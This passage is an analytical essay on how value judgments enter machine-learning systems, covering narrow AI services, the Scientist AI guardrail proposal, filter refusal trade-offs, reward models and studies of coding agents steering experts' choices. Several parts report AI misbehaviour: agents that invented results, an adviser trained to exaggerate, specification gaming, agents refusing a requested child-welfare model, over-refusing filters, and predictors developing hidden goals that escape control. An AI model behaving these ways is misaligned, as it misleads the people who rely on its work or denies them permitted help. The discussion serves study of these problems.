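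In *Gender, politics, and the theoretical virtues*, Longino (1995) argues against the idea that simplicity is a sign of truth in every context. She says only that in certain contexts the sole reasons for preferring one criterion to another are social and political, so her argument does not show that every task is value-laden. Her feminist list of criteria and the traditional list both include agreement with observation, so supporters of either would reject a program that read clear sevens as ones.

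Sterkenburg argues against Johnson using the accuracy guarantee for small sets of models in machine learning. This guarantee partly meets Longino's demand for a link between simplicity and truth. But it doesn't determine which small set to use, and if every model in a set treats a household as one person, the set may contain no good model.

### Two ways to describe value-ladenness

Those who say that every task is value-laden can accept all the results above. They can reply that sorting and proving look neutral only after someone has chosen what to sort by or which theorem to prove. Their view is also useful in practice, because an engineer who assumes that values are present somewhere is more likely to check how a program orders tied applicants than one who assumes that sorting is neutral.

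But if the claim covers sorting whole numbers as well as rating toxicity, an auditor can't use it to decide which to examine first. Sterkenburg finds this "blanket lesson" unsatisfying, although he agrees that engineers inevitably make some non-epistemic judgments when they build a learning algorithm. He leaves open whether judgments of mere convenience should be grouped with social and ethical values. If they should, nearly every program is value-laden, but most of the people affected by a program would have no reason to care that it is.

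Alternatively, tasks can be seen as value-laden to different degrees, and we can look for the steps that make them so. One measure is the share of outputs that change when people's values vary within a stated range. That share is zero for sorting whole numbers, but it was 8% for the two doctors and up to 13.6% for the moderators who chose their own juries to judge comments. This approach fits the hard cases better because it can explain why labeling a clear 7 is uncontroversial and labeling a scrawl is not.

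But a low figure can be misleading. It covers only the choice that someone thought to vary. Hospitals could have tried many cost ratios with the care-management algorithm without discovering that a different label would nearly double the share of Black patients at the top of the list. Whoever chooses the range also decides which views are reasonable enough to include. And a percentage gives every output equal weight, so a warning system whose output depended on values in only one of a million readings would score close to zero, even if that reading determined whether a commander launched missiles.

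## Whether narrow tasks spare AI developers the choice of values

If some tasks involve far fewer value judgments than others, AI developers might avoid most of these judgments by building only systems with narrow jobs. Several researchers have proposed building only narrow systems as a way to keep very capable AI safe. They worry about AI agents, which act in the world to achieve goals. An agent whose goals differed slightly from what people want could do great harm, and nobody knows how to write down everything people want. A system that only translates documents or predicts events may not need a complete description of what people want.

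### Bounded services

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that many separate AI services could together do everything people might want from one all-purpose agent. Each service would perform a bounded task with limited time and resources. A translation program, for example, benefits from broad knowledge of sport, chemistry and human motives, but it only turns text in one language into text in another. Developers trained such programs on tens of millions of sentence pairs without having to define translation formally.

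Medical research is a harder case. Nate Soares imagined a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and kidnaps people to experiment on, because its instructions don't rule this out. Drexler replies that nobody needs to give the whole job to one system. Some services would model cells, others would run experiments or compare proposals, and regulators, doctors and patients would keep the powers they have now. On this view, automating the research doesn't require a definition of human welfare.

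Developers could limit advice in a similar way. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points to any client who follows it. If the adviser describes it frankly, 50% of clients accept it, and if the adviser exaggerates, 90% do. An adviser trained to maximise results would average 5 points by being frank and 9 by exaggerating, so training would favour exaggeration. Drexler proposes scoring a plan by how well it works if the client follows it, which gives 10 points for either description. The adviser could then list options with their costs, benefits and risks, drop any option that another beats on every count, and let the client choose.

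Even in a narrow task, someone has to decide what to count. Suppose patients who take a cancer drug at home die slightly sooner and have slightly more nausea than those who get an infusion in hospital. A service that compares only survival and nausea would drop the home treatment, although a patient who hates hospitals might prefer it. Translation involves similar choices. Turkish has a single pronoun for "he" and "she", so a program that translates a sentence about a doctor into English has to choose how to refer to the doctor.

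A service therefore does not need a complete theory of welfare, but it does need answers to smaller questions about what is good for people. Drexler says that value problems remain under this approach but are "bounded and mitigated", and he notes that choosing between research proposals means weighing their good and bad effects on people.

### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose Scientist AI, a powerful system that isn't an agent. They argue that an AI system risks escaping human control only if it has intelligence, the ability to act and goals. Scientist AI would be intelligent, but its only action would be to report how probable something is, and its training would give it no preference about what happens.

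Under their strict definition of a preference, a classifier trained in the ordinary way on log loss has no goal, but one that counts one class twice as heavily as another "does have a preference". The proposal is therefore consistent with Elkan's advice to apply the costs of errors only after training, which omniprediction supports mathematically.

A later paper by some of the same researchers argues that training is unlikely to give such a system hidden goals. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, would train it to treat most text as evidence that somebody said something, so that it learns to explain people's goals without adopting them. Training would also never reward the system for the effects of its answers on the world. Under these and other assumptions, they prove that

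chance that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Suppose randomly initialised predictors are sorted into groups whose members have about the same training loss. R is the share of dangerous predictors in the group where that share is largest, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share in any group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

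They expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot's replies, and to harm 100 users it must wrongly approve 100 replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and in practice the errors would probably be related. A predictor that fails to recognise one kind of manipulation is likely to miss it in every conversation, so the true share could be far larger. They acknowledge that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice.

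*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. This conclusion applies only to the danger that the predictor develops its own goals. The statement says its argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, one-off honest mistakes or larger agents built on top of the predictor.

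### What people must decide before a guardrail can work

Both papers propose using the predictor as a guardrail, a check that blocks another AI system's action or answer if harm is too likely. A guardrail needs a definition of harm, and the predictor can't supply one. Bengio and colleagues would have it treat a sentence such as "torture is wrong" as something a person said, and they don't guarantee that it would arrive at the moral truth. They say that choosing which events count as harmful is a normative decision for people to make, and they leave it open. They add that a definition in which a powerful system could find no loopholes would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself, but that a guardrail can work with an imperfect one.

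Some of their examples of harm are easier to agree on than others. Few people would want an AI system to stop humans from shutting it down. Another example is a concentration of economic or political resources in one actor "beyond a specified threshold", and people disagree about how much wealth or power is too much.

The choice of harm can also affect the predictor itself. The 2026 paper requires training to give at least a minimum share of its weight to questions about the chosen harm. When computing power is limited, this will probably make the predictor more accurate about listed harms than unlisted ones. With unlimited computing power it would make no difference, because every answer would be as accurate as the data allowed.

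People may also interpret the same definition differently. Suppose a guardrail gives 90% of the weight to a narrow reading of "harm", under which an action has a 1% chance of causing it, and 10% to a broad reading, under which the chance is 20%. The weighted average is 2.9%. In the 2025 proposal, the guardrail instead estimates the chance that an action violates at least one plausible reading, which here is at least 20%. With a 5% limit, the action passes under the average but fails under the 2025 rule. The 2025 rule therefore gives people with the broadest idea of harm something close to a veto, if somebody counts their reading as plausible.

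The limit is another choice, and so is the scale on which to measure risk. In the 2026 paper, the guardrail withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, α. If p₁ is the chance of harm when the system gives the answer and p₀ is the chance when it does not, the increase is

ln[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − ln[p₀ / (1 − p₀)]

An increase in the probability of harm from one in a million to two in a million raises the log-odds by 0.69, and so does an increase from 10% to 18.2%. A guardrail with α set at 0.5 would block an answer that caused either increase, although the second adds about 82,000 times as much expected harm as the first. Someone who wants to prevent as much harm as possible for each blocked answer would measure the increase in probability instead.

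The designers also have to decide how bad it is to block an answer. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious option, and say that cases where silence is risky need a separate analysis. Their example of the mental-health chatbot may be such a case, since a user in distress who gets no reply could come to harm. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a version in which the predictor estimates an action's likely benefits as well as its harms, for example before an AI agent installs a software patch. If the patch would close a security hole but take a hospital's records offline for an hour, someone has to decide how much each effect matters.

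Small risks can also add up over many answers. The 2026 paper sets a limit on the total and suggests that designers could share it out equally or through a running budget. Early users could use up most of a running budget, and the system might then refuse later users whose requests were no riskier.

### A filter for 10 million requests

Suppose an AI company receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful by its own definition. Its filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest. A looser setting catches 90% and wrongly blocks 0.05%.

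| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests blocked | 990 | 900 |
| Harmful requests answered | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,995 | About 5,000 |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | 1.9% | 15% |

The strict setting blocks about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. Compared with the loose setting, it stops 90 more harmful requests and blocks about 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 500 for each extra harmful one. A company should therefore choose the strict setting only if it thinks answering a harmful request is more than about 500 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. How much worse it is depends partly on what the filter is for. Many people would accept 500 needless refusals to stop one request for help with a deadly weapon, but few would accept that many to stop one rude joke.

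Published figures are in a similar range. In early 2025 Anthropic reported that classifiers built to detect requests for help with weapons of mass destruction raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which would be 38,000 of the 10 million requests in the example. In early 2026 it reported that a newer version refused 0.05%, which would be 5,000 requests. Some of these refusals may have been correct, but most must have been mistakes if harmful requests are as rare as in the example. A company with a better filter still has to choose a setting.

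The share of blocks that are correct also depends on how many of the requests are harmful. If 1% were harmful, the strict setting would block 99,000 harmful requests and 49,500 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its blocks would be correct. If the company tested the filter on a collection in which half the requests were harmful, 99.5% of the blocks would be correct. Quoting that figure to customers would badly mislead them about how often a blocked request is harmful.

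A low overall error rate, such as 0.5%, can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose all 49,995 wrongful blocks fell on 200,000 requests from nurses, pharmacists and chemistry teachers, who often ask about poisons for good reasons. The filter would wrongly refuse a quarter of their requests and none of anyone else's. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the company should minimise total errors or protect the people who suffer most of them.

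### Few choices, openly made

A defender of narrow AI can accept all of this and reply that few choices remain. A general agent might make thousands of unforeseen value judgments, whereas a filter needs only a definition of harm, a limit, a view of how bad a wrongful block is and an estimate of the base rate. A company can publish these and let critics challenge them. It can also change the limit in an afternoon without retraining the predictor. Bengio and colleagues' design requires every choice made outside the predictor to follow explicit, audited rules.

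The reply is strong when a filter covers one severe harm. People with very different values may agree that an AI system shouldn't help anyone start an epidemic, and changing the ratio from 1,000 to 2,000 may affect few requests. The reply becomes weaker as the filter covers more harms. To build a guardrail for an agent that can send emails, spend money and edit medical records, developers have to take positions on privacy, debt and consent, and their list of harms may grow from one line to something like a legal code.

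Revising the filter also depends on noticing its errors. A nurse whose question the filter blocks can complain, but the company may never learn that the filter missed a harmful request. A company that adjusts the filter mainly in response to complaints will tend to loosen it over time, even if no one decided that harmful requests matter less.

Restricting AI to predictions is a serious proposal for preventing systems from developing goals of their own. It also makes the choice of values visible, but developers still have to make that choice.

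### Reward models

The same choices shape chatbots through reward models, which developers use to train them. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to give the preferred replies higher scores. Further training then adjusts the chatbot to produce replies with high scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two replies, the usual formula is

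share of raters who prefer A = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose users ask for comments on their poems. Reply A is blunt and reply B is gentle, and 80% of experienced writers but only 10% of beginners prefer A. If 70% of the raters are experienced writers, 59% of raters prefer A (0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10%), so A gets the higher score. If half are experienced writers, 45% prefer A, so B gets the higher score. As with toxicity labels, the result depends on which raters the developers recruited.

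The next stage of training can exaggerate a small majority. Developers usually include a penalty, with a strength called β, for moving the chatbot away from its earlier behaviour. If the chatbot initially gave the two replies equally often, then after ideal training

odds of reply A = e^((r_A − r_B) / β)

When 59% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, A's score is 0.364 higher. With β at 1, the chatbot gives A 59% of the time, which matches the raters. With β at 0.1, it gives A 97% of the time, although 41% of raters preferred B. An engineer may choose β to keep the chatbot's writing fluent without considering that the choice also determines how much a minority's preferences count.

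LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, criticises this method because it aligns chatbots with average preferences and obscures legitimate differences. LaCroix accepts that developers could preserve these differences but thinks commercial pressure for one consistent product discourages them from doing so.

Grading rules also involve value judgments. Suppose graders score replies from 0 to 10 for helpfulness and for safety. One reply gets 8 for helpfulness and 6 for safety, and a more cautious one gets 4 and 9. With equal weights, the first reply wins 14 to 13. If safety counts double, the cautious reply wins 22 to 20. They tie when safety counts for a third more than helpfulness. A developer who sets the weight is therefore choosing how much help to give up for caution.

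Drexler suggested that models of human approval, trained on sources such as news, fiction, advice columns and court records, could help check the plans of other AI systems. These models would have to allow for differences in what people prefer and in how they judge other people's preferences. Drexler thought criteria for approval might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs.

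### Whether an aligned system needs the right values

Researchers disagree about whether choices like these belong to the alignment problem. In a 2018 essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined an aligned system as one that is trying to do what its operator wants, a property often called intent alignment. Such a system can still make mistakes, including about what the operator wants. A filter that applies a company's ratio of 100 to 1 could be part of a system aligned in this sense, even if the ratio should have been 1,000 to 1. Under this definition, engineers do not have to settle what is good before they work on preventing a system from pursuing its own goals, and people with opposite politics have the same reason to want that work to succeed.

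Intent alignment gives less guidance when the operator has no clear wish. A company that asks for a filter against "harmful" requests may never have considered requests from a chemistry teacher. The system can then only ask the company or guess what it would say. Intent alignment also leaves out the teacher's own wishes, since the company is the operator.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel divides alignment into a technical part, how to make a system reliably follow values or principles, and a normative part, which values or principles it should follow. He argues that the two are connected. One reason, according to *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), is that possible targets, such as instructions, preferences and a person's interests, differ in how much reliable data exists about them and what that data costs. A chatbot company can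 cheaply record which reply a user clicks on, but finding out whether the reply was good for the user might take months. An engineer who picks a method that needs millions of examples therefore makes it likely that the chatbot will follow clicks.

The connection between the technical and normative parts of alignment is easy to miss if different people work on each. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a survey, found that normative research was rarer and usually stayed at a high level, without producing a process anyone could follow. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) warns that technical work alone would provide a way to align AI without establishing what to align it to.

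LaCroix considers the division into technical and normative parts too narrow, since both concern the system's objective. Drawing on the economics of delegation, in which one party acts on behalf of another, LaCroix argues that alignment can fail in three respects:

- objectives, when a measurable target doesn't match the real goal;
- information, when people can't see or check what the system does;
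- principals, when the system serves some people at the expense of others.

A company could choose the right target for its filter and still have no way to check whether blocked requests were harmless. Even if it could check, it could still serve its own interests better than its users'. LaCroix therefore asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve that.

This account supports part of the case for narrow AI. LaCroix attributes some of the success of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, to its narrow target and the small number of people with a direct stake in it. Alignment should become harder as systems become more general and affect more people, whose aims are more likely to conflict.

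LaCroix goes too far in claiming that nobody can measure misalignment when a goal is complex. LaCroix argues that anyone with a reliable measure of the gap between a target and the real goal could use it to build a better target. But a measure can be good enough to reveal a fault without being complete enough to train on. By counting patients' chronic illnesses, Obermeyer and colleagues were able to show that a health algorithm underestimated how ill Black patients were, without needing a complete definition of health.

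### What better instructions would fix

Whether hidden values in classifiers are a small version of the alignment problem depends on the specific complaint. The table applies this distinction to a bank's lending model and to a future agent that might replace it.

| Complaint | Would clearer instructions from the bank fix it? |
|---|---|
| The model predicts late payment, but the bank wanted to predict profit | Yes, if the bank has the data |
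| An engineer left the cut-off at 50%, but the bank thinks a default is five times as bad as a lost customer | Yes |
| The model refuses people who would benefit from a loan | No, because the bank and the applicants want different decisions |
| An agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it | No, because the agent may not follow the instructions |

The first two complaints are about a gap between what the bank wants and what its model does. Christiano's definition covers a similar gap in more capable systems, although a classifier doesn't try to do anything. The third complaint would remain even if the model did exactly what the bank wants, and it involves the kind of conflict that Gabriel and LaCroix treat as central to alignment. A loan classifier is a good way to test ideas about both problems, because researchers can change its label or threshold and count who gains and who loses.

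The danger that an AI will resist correction has no real counterpart in a loan classifier, which doesn't resist when someone changes a bad threshold. The work on Scientist AI is mainly about this danger, and studying thresholds and labels won't show how to prevent it.

Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, likewise see continuity with older technologies but argue that modern AI's combination of intelligence and autonomy creates new difficulties. They also observe that most technical work is framed around one person instructing one agent, which leaves out conflicts such as the one between the bank and its applicants. Greater autonomy increases the number of choices that instructions don't cover. A bank's engineers have to pick a label and a threshold before a classifier can run, but an agent told only to reduce the bank's losses could pick both itself.

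## Who makes these choices: modellers, lawmakers, the public or an AI agent

Researchers and companies increasingly ask AI agents to build their models. A survey by Anthropic found that 39% of economists and 25% of political scientists used coding agents, compared with 6% of public health researchers. An analyst who asks an agent to "predict which loans will go bad" may leave it to choose the label, the training records and the threshold. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence.

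### Coin flips behind the advice

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, published in October 2026, tested this assumption with 50 professional analysts. Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to evaluate an advisory service at a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to expand the service if it raised farms' productivity by about 3–4%, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity. The analysts had to make four decisions on which experts could defend either option:

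- whether to measure yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost;
- whether to compare changes over time or compare farms directly with statistical adjustments;
- whether to estimate the effect on enrolled farms or on the whole membership;
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more.

They then recommended what the board should do. For each analyst and each decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

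The choice between statistical methods is mainly epistemic, but the choice of weights also depends on whose gains matter. Suppose 80 small farms produce 10 tonnes each and gain 6% from the advice, while 20 large farms produce 160 tonnes each and gain 1%. The average farm gains 5%, which is above the board's threshold, but total output rises from 4,000 tonnes to 4,080, and that 2% gain is below the threshold. The board would expand the service if it cared equally about each farmer and discontinue it if it cared about the total harvest.

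The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, when chance alone would give 50%. If a share f of decisions simply followed the agent and the rest were unaffected by it, the rate of agreement would be

f + (1 − f) / 2 = 0.86

which makes f equal to 72%. The researchers' own estimate of the agent's effect was also 72 percentage points. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, agreement was 90% on the weights and 82% on the statistical method. So the analysts deferred to the agent about whose gains to count at least as readily as they did about statistics.

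In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. The analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. These cases are few, but they suggest that the agent influenced even analysts who already had a preference.

The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Of the analysts whose agent favoured expansion, 54% recommended expanding the service, compared with 36% of those whose agent opposed it. The estimated effect was 17 points (p = 0.069), which could be due to chance. But by then the earlier choices had largely determined whether the analysts' estimates passed the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

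Afterwards, 52% of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Turner (2026) concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* that asking people how much they relied on AI does not reveal how much it influenced them.

### Fewer mistakes, more deference

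The same study gives a reason to use agents anyway. Another 11 analysts did the task without the agent, and 6 of their analyses had serious flaws, compared with 3 of the 50 done with it. They also took longer, with a median of 90 minutes instead of 65. But these 11 had chosen to work without the agent, so they may have differed from the others in skill or care. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to work with or without the agent could show how much of the difference the agent caused.

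*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026) reports a less favourable result. Twenty professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more of the work finished more of it but were also more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, so they finished less. The two studies are compatible, because using an agent may prevent many errors while relying on it too heavily lets others go unnoticed. Both studies are too small to show how these effects balance.

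KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) sets out other limits of the coin-flip study. The study used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the statistical methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after 17 participants had started. They also instructed the agent to argue for one side. People don't normally give agents such instructions, so in ordinary use the agent might press its view less.

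When the researchers assigned the agent no side, it still picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Coin flips would at least lead different analysts to different choices. If a thousand organisations use the same agent without assigning it a side, most of them may weight farms the same way, and their agreement could look like independent confirmation.

### What AI models choose to predict

Both options in the farming study were defensible, but Zhang and Coston studied a choice where one option was wrong for the stated purpose. They asked 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for prediction tasks in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In each task, past decisions had changed the recorded outcomes, but the goal was to predict what would happen without intervention.

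The researchers sent each model seven versions of the request, each 30 times per dataset. The shortest version described the data and the general setting. Others explained in ordinary language how interventions affect outcomes and how staff would use the predictions, or added a formal target, an assumption or a procedure. The table shows how often the models wrote code for the intended target.

| Models and request | Child welfare | Healthcare | Employment |
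|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Six older models, setting explained | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Five newer models, setting explained | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The newer models could clearly write the right code but often didn't without guidance. The employment data come from a job-training programme that causal inference researchers have studied for decades, and Zhang and Coston suspect the models had seen some of this research in training. Results also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 24 of the 34 successful child-welfare responses, so an agency's choice of supplier could determine which families looked most at risk.

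In 57% of the newer models' unguided child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned that past interventions had affected the outcomes, but the code did not account for this. Most of these responses included a warning that the predictions did not show the risk without intervention. A careful reader could act on that warning, but someone who only ran the code would not see it.

The intended target was right only because Zhang and Coston had specified a goal. In the employment task, that goal was to help the people who would earn least without training, and an agency that wanted to raise earnings as much as possible would need a different target. In the healthcare task, even the successful responses predicted medical costs, so a model could get a perfect score and still reproduce the fault that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

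Agents sometimes also decide whether a task should go ahead. In 44 child-welfare responses, 43 of them from one OpenAI model, the agent declined to build the predictor. Many people share the doubts these responses expressed about scoring families, but an agency that wants a different answer can switch to another model.

### Thousands of analyses of the same data

An analyst who is told exactly what to estimate still has many choices to make. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave AI agents a dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the 29 human teams that had already tested it on the same data, 20 found significant evidence for it and 9 did not.

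The researchers ran 4,946 analyses with four models on three datasets. A separate AI auditor read the full record of each run and rejected a third of them, for example because the agent had invented results. On American election surveys, some of the analyses that passed found that watching more television news made people's policy views fit their declared ideology more closely, while others found the opposite. The differences came from decisions such as which other variables to adjust for and whether to pool data from several elections.

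The researchers also varied the agent's persona, the attitude it was instructed to adopt. They told the most sceptical agent that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged the most committed one to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses supporting the hypothesis differed between the two by 34 percentage points on the election surveys and 66 on data about programmers. The auditor rejected 57% of runs with the most committed persona, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. These rejections narrowed the gap in support but did not close it. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference.

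Most of this variation doesn't reflect a conflict of values. How to pool election surveys is largely an epistemic question, and searching for a favourable result is bad practice whatever one's politics. The models also date from 2025, so newer ones may respond differently to pressure. Still, the experiment shows that whoever writes the instructions or picks the model can influence a conclusion, even when the task is well specified and the work passes an audit.

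When analyses take little effort, it is also easy to choose a conclusion first and then find an analysis that supports it. Suppose 30% of acceptable analyses support a hypothesis. Someone who runs ten independent agents has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one supporting analysis, and can publish only that one. An honest analyst can report all ten results and show which decisions changed the answer. Bertran and colleagues recommend this kind of reporting, along with publishing the exact instructions given to the agents.

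### Experts who decide and disclose

One view is that experts should make the value judgments and disclose them. Experts understand what the options involve and can often foresee harms that a layperson would miss, while disclosure lets others object. Turner similarly wants analysts who use AI to be able to explain why their choices fit the question and how other choices might change the conclusion.

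In *The Limits of Value Transparency in Machine Learning* (2022), the philosopher Rune Nyrup distinguishes explaining how a system works from disclosing the values behind it. Nyrup also distinguishes disclosure after the system is built from disclosure beforehand, while people can still influence the design, and argues that disclosure afterwards is well suited only to value judgments in problem formulation. For example, a company can state that its algorithm predicts costs, and a doctor can reply that it should predict illness.

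Disclosing value judgments afterwards works less well for inductive risk, because engineers decide many times during a project that some error is small enough to ignore. Few of them could later list every such decision or say what they had assumed about the harm the error could cause.

Disclosing value judgments beforehand does not account for specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. For example, a platform might train a system to increase the time people spend reading, and the system might do this by showing them posts that make them angry. The designers could not have disclosed a judgment that more reading was worth more anger, because they never made one.

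The coin-flip study raises a problem that Nyrup's paper came too early to consider. Most analysts gave reasons for their choices without mentioning the agent that had supplied them. An expert can disclose that a model weights farms by production, and sincerely give a reason, without readers learning that the expert had barely considered the alternative. Agents could reduce this problem by giving the best case for each option, or by asking for the analyst's view before offering their own, as the researchers suggest. Analysts can also write down their preference before using the agent.

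Knowing how to estimate a farm's productivity doesn't qualify an expert to decide whether small farmers matter as much as large ones, even if the expert is fully aware of making that judgment and honest about it. Disclosing the decision informs the farmers but gives them no power to change it.

### What EU law makes developers write down

Legislators, unlike engineers, have the authority to settle conflicts of interest. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of "high-risk" systems to prepare technical documentation before selling those systems. Under *Annex 4*, this must include the main design choices, with their rationale and assumptions, and "what the system is designed to optimise for". A company that supplies a bank with a credit model would have to write down whether the model predicts late payment or profit.

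The documentation must also cover decisions about trade-offs, but only those in the technical solutions that developers adopt to meet the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. For example, if a developer gave up some accuracy to make a model easier for staff to oversee, the documentation should record it. The wording does not clearly require a lender to explain why it counted its own losses and not those of borrowers.

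These duties do not yet apply. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment moved the date for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes credit scoring, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices, the date is August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act will take full effect. A tumour detector may therefore come under the same duty eight months after a credit model. A platform's ordinary toxicity filter is not on the high-risk list.

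Some critics of the amendment think the Act requires too much, and others think it requires too little. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the demands on high-risk systems are excessive and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly allow more time. A small company may indeed spend heavily on paperwork that few people read. The documentation is for regulators, and the Act doesn't require companies to show it to applicants whom a model refuses.

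A more serious weakness is that requiring modellers to document a value judgment doesn't determine what that judgment should be. A lender can comply by writing that its model maximises profit and attaching a rationale. An AI agent could even write the rationale, and if the analysts in the farming study are typical, the staff who sign it may believe it is their own. Legislators can forbid certain choices, as US law does with intentional discrimination in lending. But they can't set a cost ratio for every classifier, and a later government can withdraw an earlier one's requirements, as happened with Regulation B.

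### Asking the people affected

The people who bear the consequences could help make the decisions. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues tried this in *WeBuildAI* (2019) with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity whose volunteers drive surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that feed people. For each donation, staff had to choose a recipient, weighing a short drive against the needs of poorer or less well-served areas.

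Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of their own views. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients, for example a nearby one that had recently received food and a distant one in a poorer neighbourhood. A program used these answers to learn how much weight each person gave to factors such as travel time and poverty. For every new donation, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients, and a voting rule combined the rankings into a shortlist.

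Participants felt confident that the models represented their beliefs, and they thought the process was fair. When the researchers applied the combined algorithm to past donations, it sent more food to needier areas than staff had, and the average journey was not noticeably longer. Building the models also helped the charity notice inconsistencies in how its staff made decisions. These results are encouraging evidence that ordinary people can set the weights in a real system, though a test on past donations can't show how drivers and recipients would have responded over time.

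The researchers still made choices that affected the result. They combined the rankings with the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every ranking. Suppose five participants rank three food pantries. Three of them put X first, Y second and Z third, and the other two put Y first, Z second and X third. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, Y wins with 7 points, ahead of X with 6 and Z with 2, even though most participants ranked X first.

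| Pantry | Points from three participants | Points from two participants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Y | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Z | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Y gets the food, although a majority put X first. Someone who thinks the majority should win would want a different rule, while someone who wants a choice everybody can live with may prefer this one. Participants could also vote on the voting rule, but they would need a rule for that vote.

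Organisers also decide whom to invite, how much each group's vote counts and which questions to ask. In 2020 Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing", in which organisations use consultation to make a project look legitimate without giving up control of it. A lender could invite borrowers to choose between two thresholds after it had decided to predict profit. The food charity was also an unusually easy case, because everyone involved wanted to feed hungry people. The interests of lenders and applicants conflict more, and the people a model will refuse next year don't yet know they will be refused.

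### Letting users set the values

Engineers could also build tools that let users set the values themselves. Omnipredictors let a user decide after training how much worse one kind of error is than another, and jury learning lets a moderator choose whose judgments count. This avoids imposing one answer on people who disagree. It works best when the user also bears the consequences, as when a woman and her doctor decide at what risk she would take tamoxifen.

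Most users of classifiers make decisions about other people. A bank that sets its own cost ratio can ignore how a refusal harms the applicant, and a moderator who picks a jury decides what other people may say. In these cases, giving users control settles the conflict in favour of whoever operates the software. A law could restrict the settings, but legislators would then be making part of the decision again.

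Even users who decide only for themselves may not decide independently. Few people have a cost ratio in mind before someone asks for one, and many will ask an AI agent to explain the options. KIberblick compares the agent's influence in the farming study to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first suggestion heard. The agent stated its position before the analyst did in 77% of decisions, and in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. A patient who asked such an agent what threshold to use might adopt its answer and remember it as her own.
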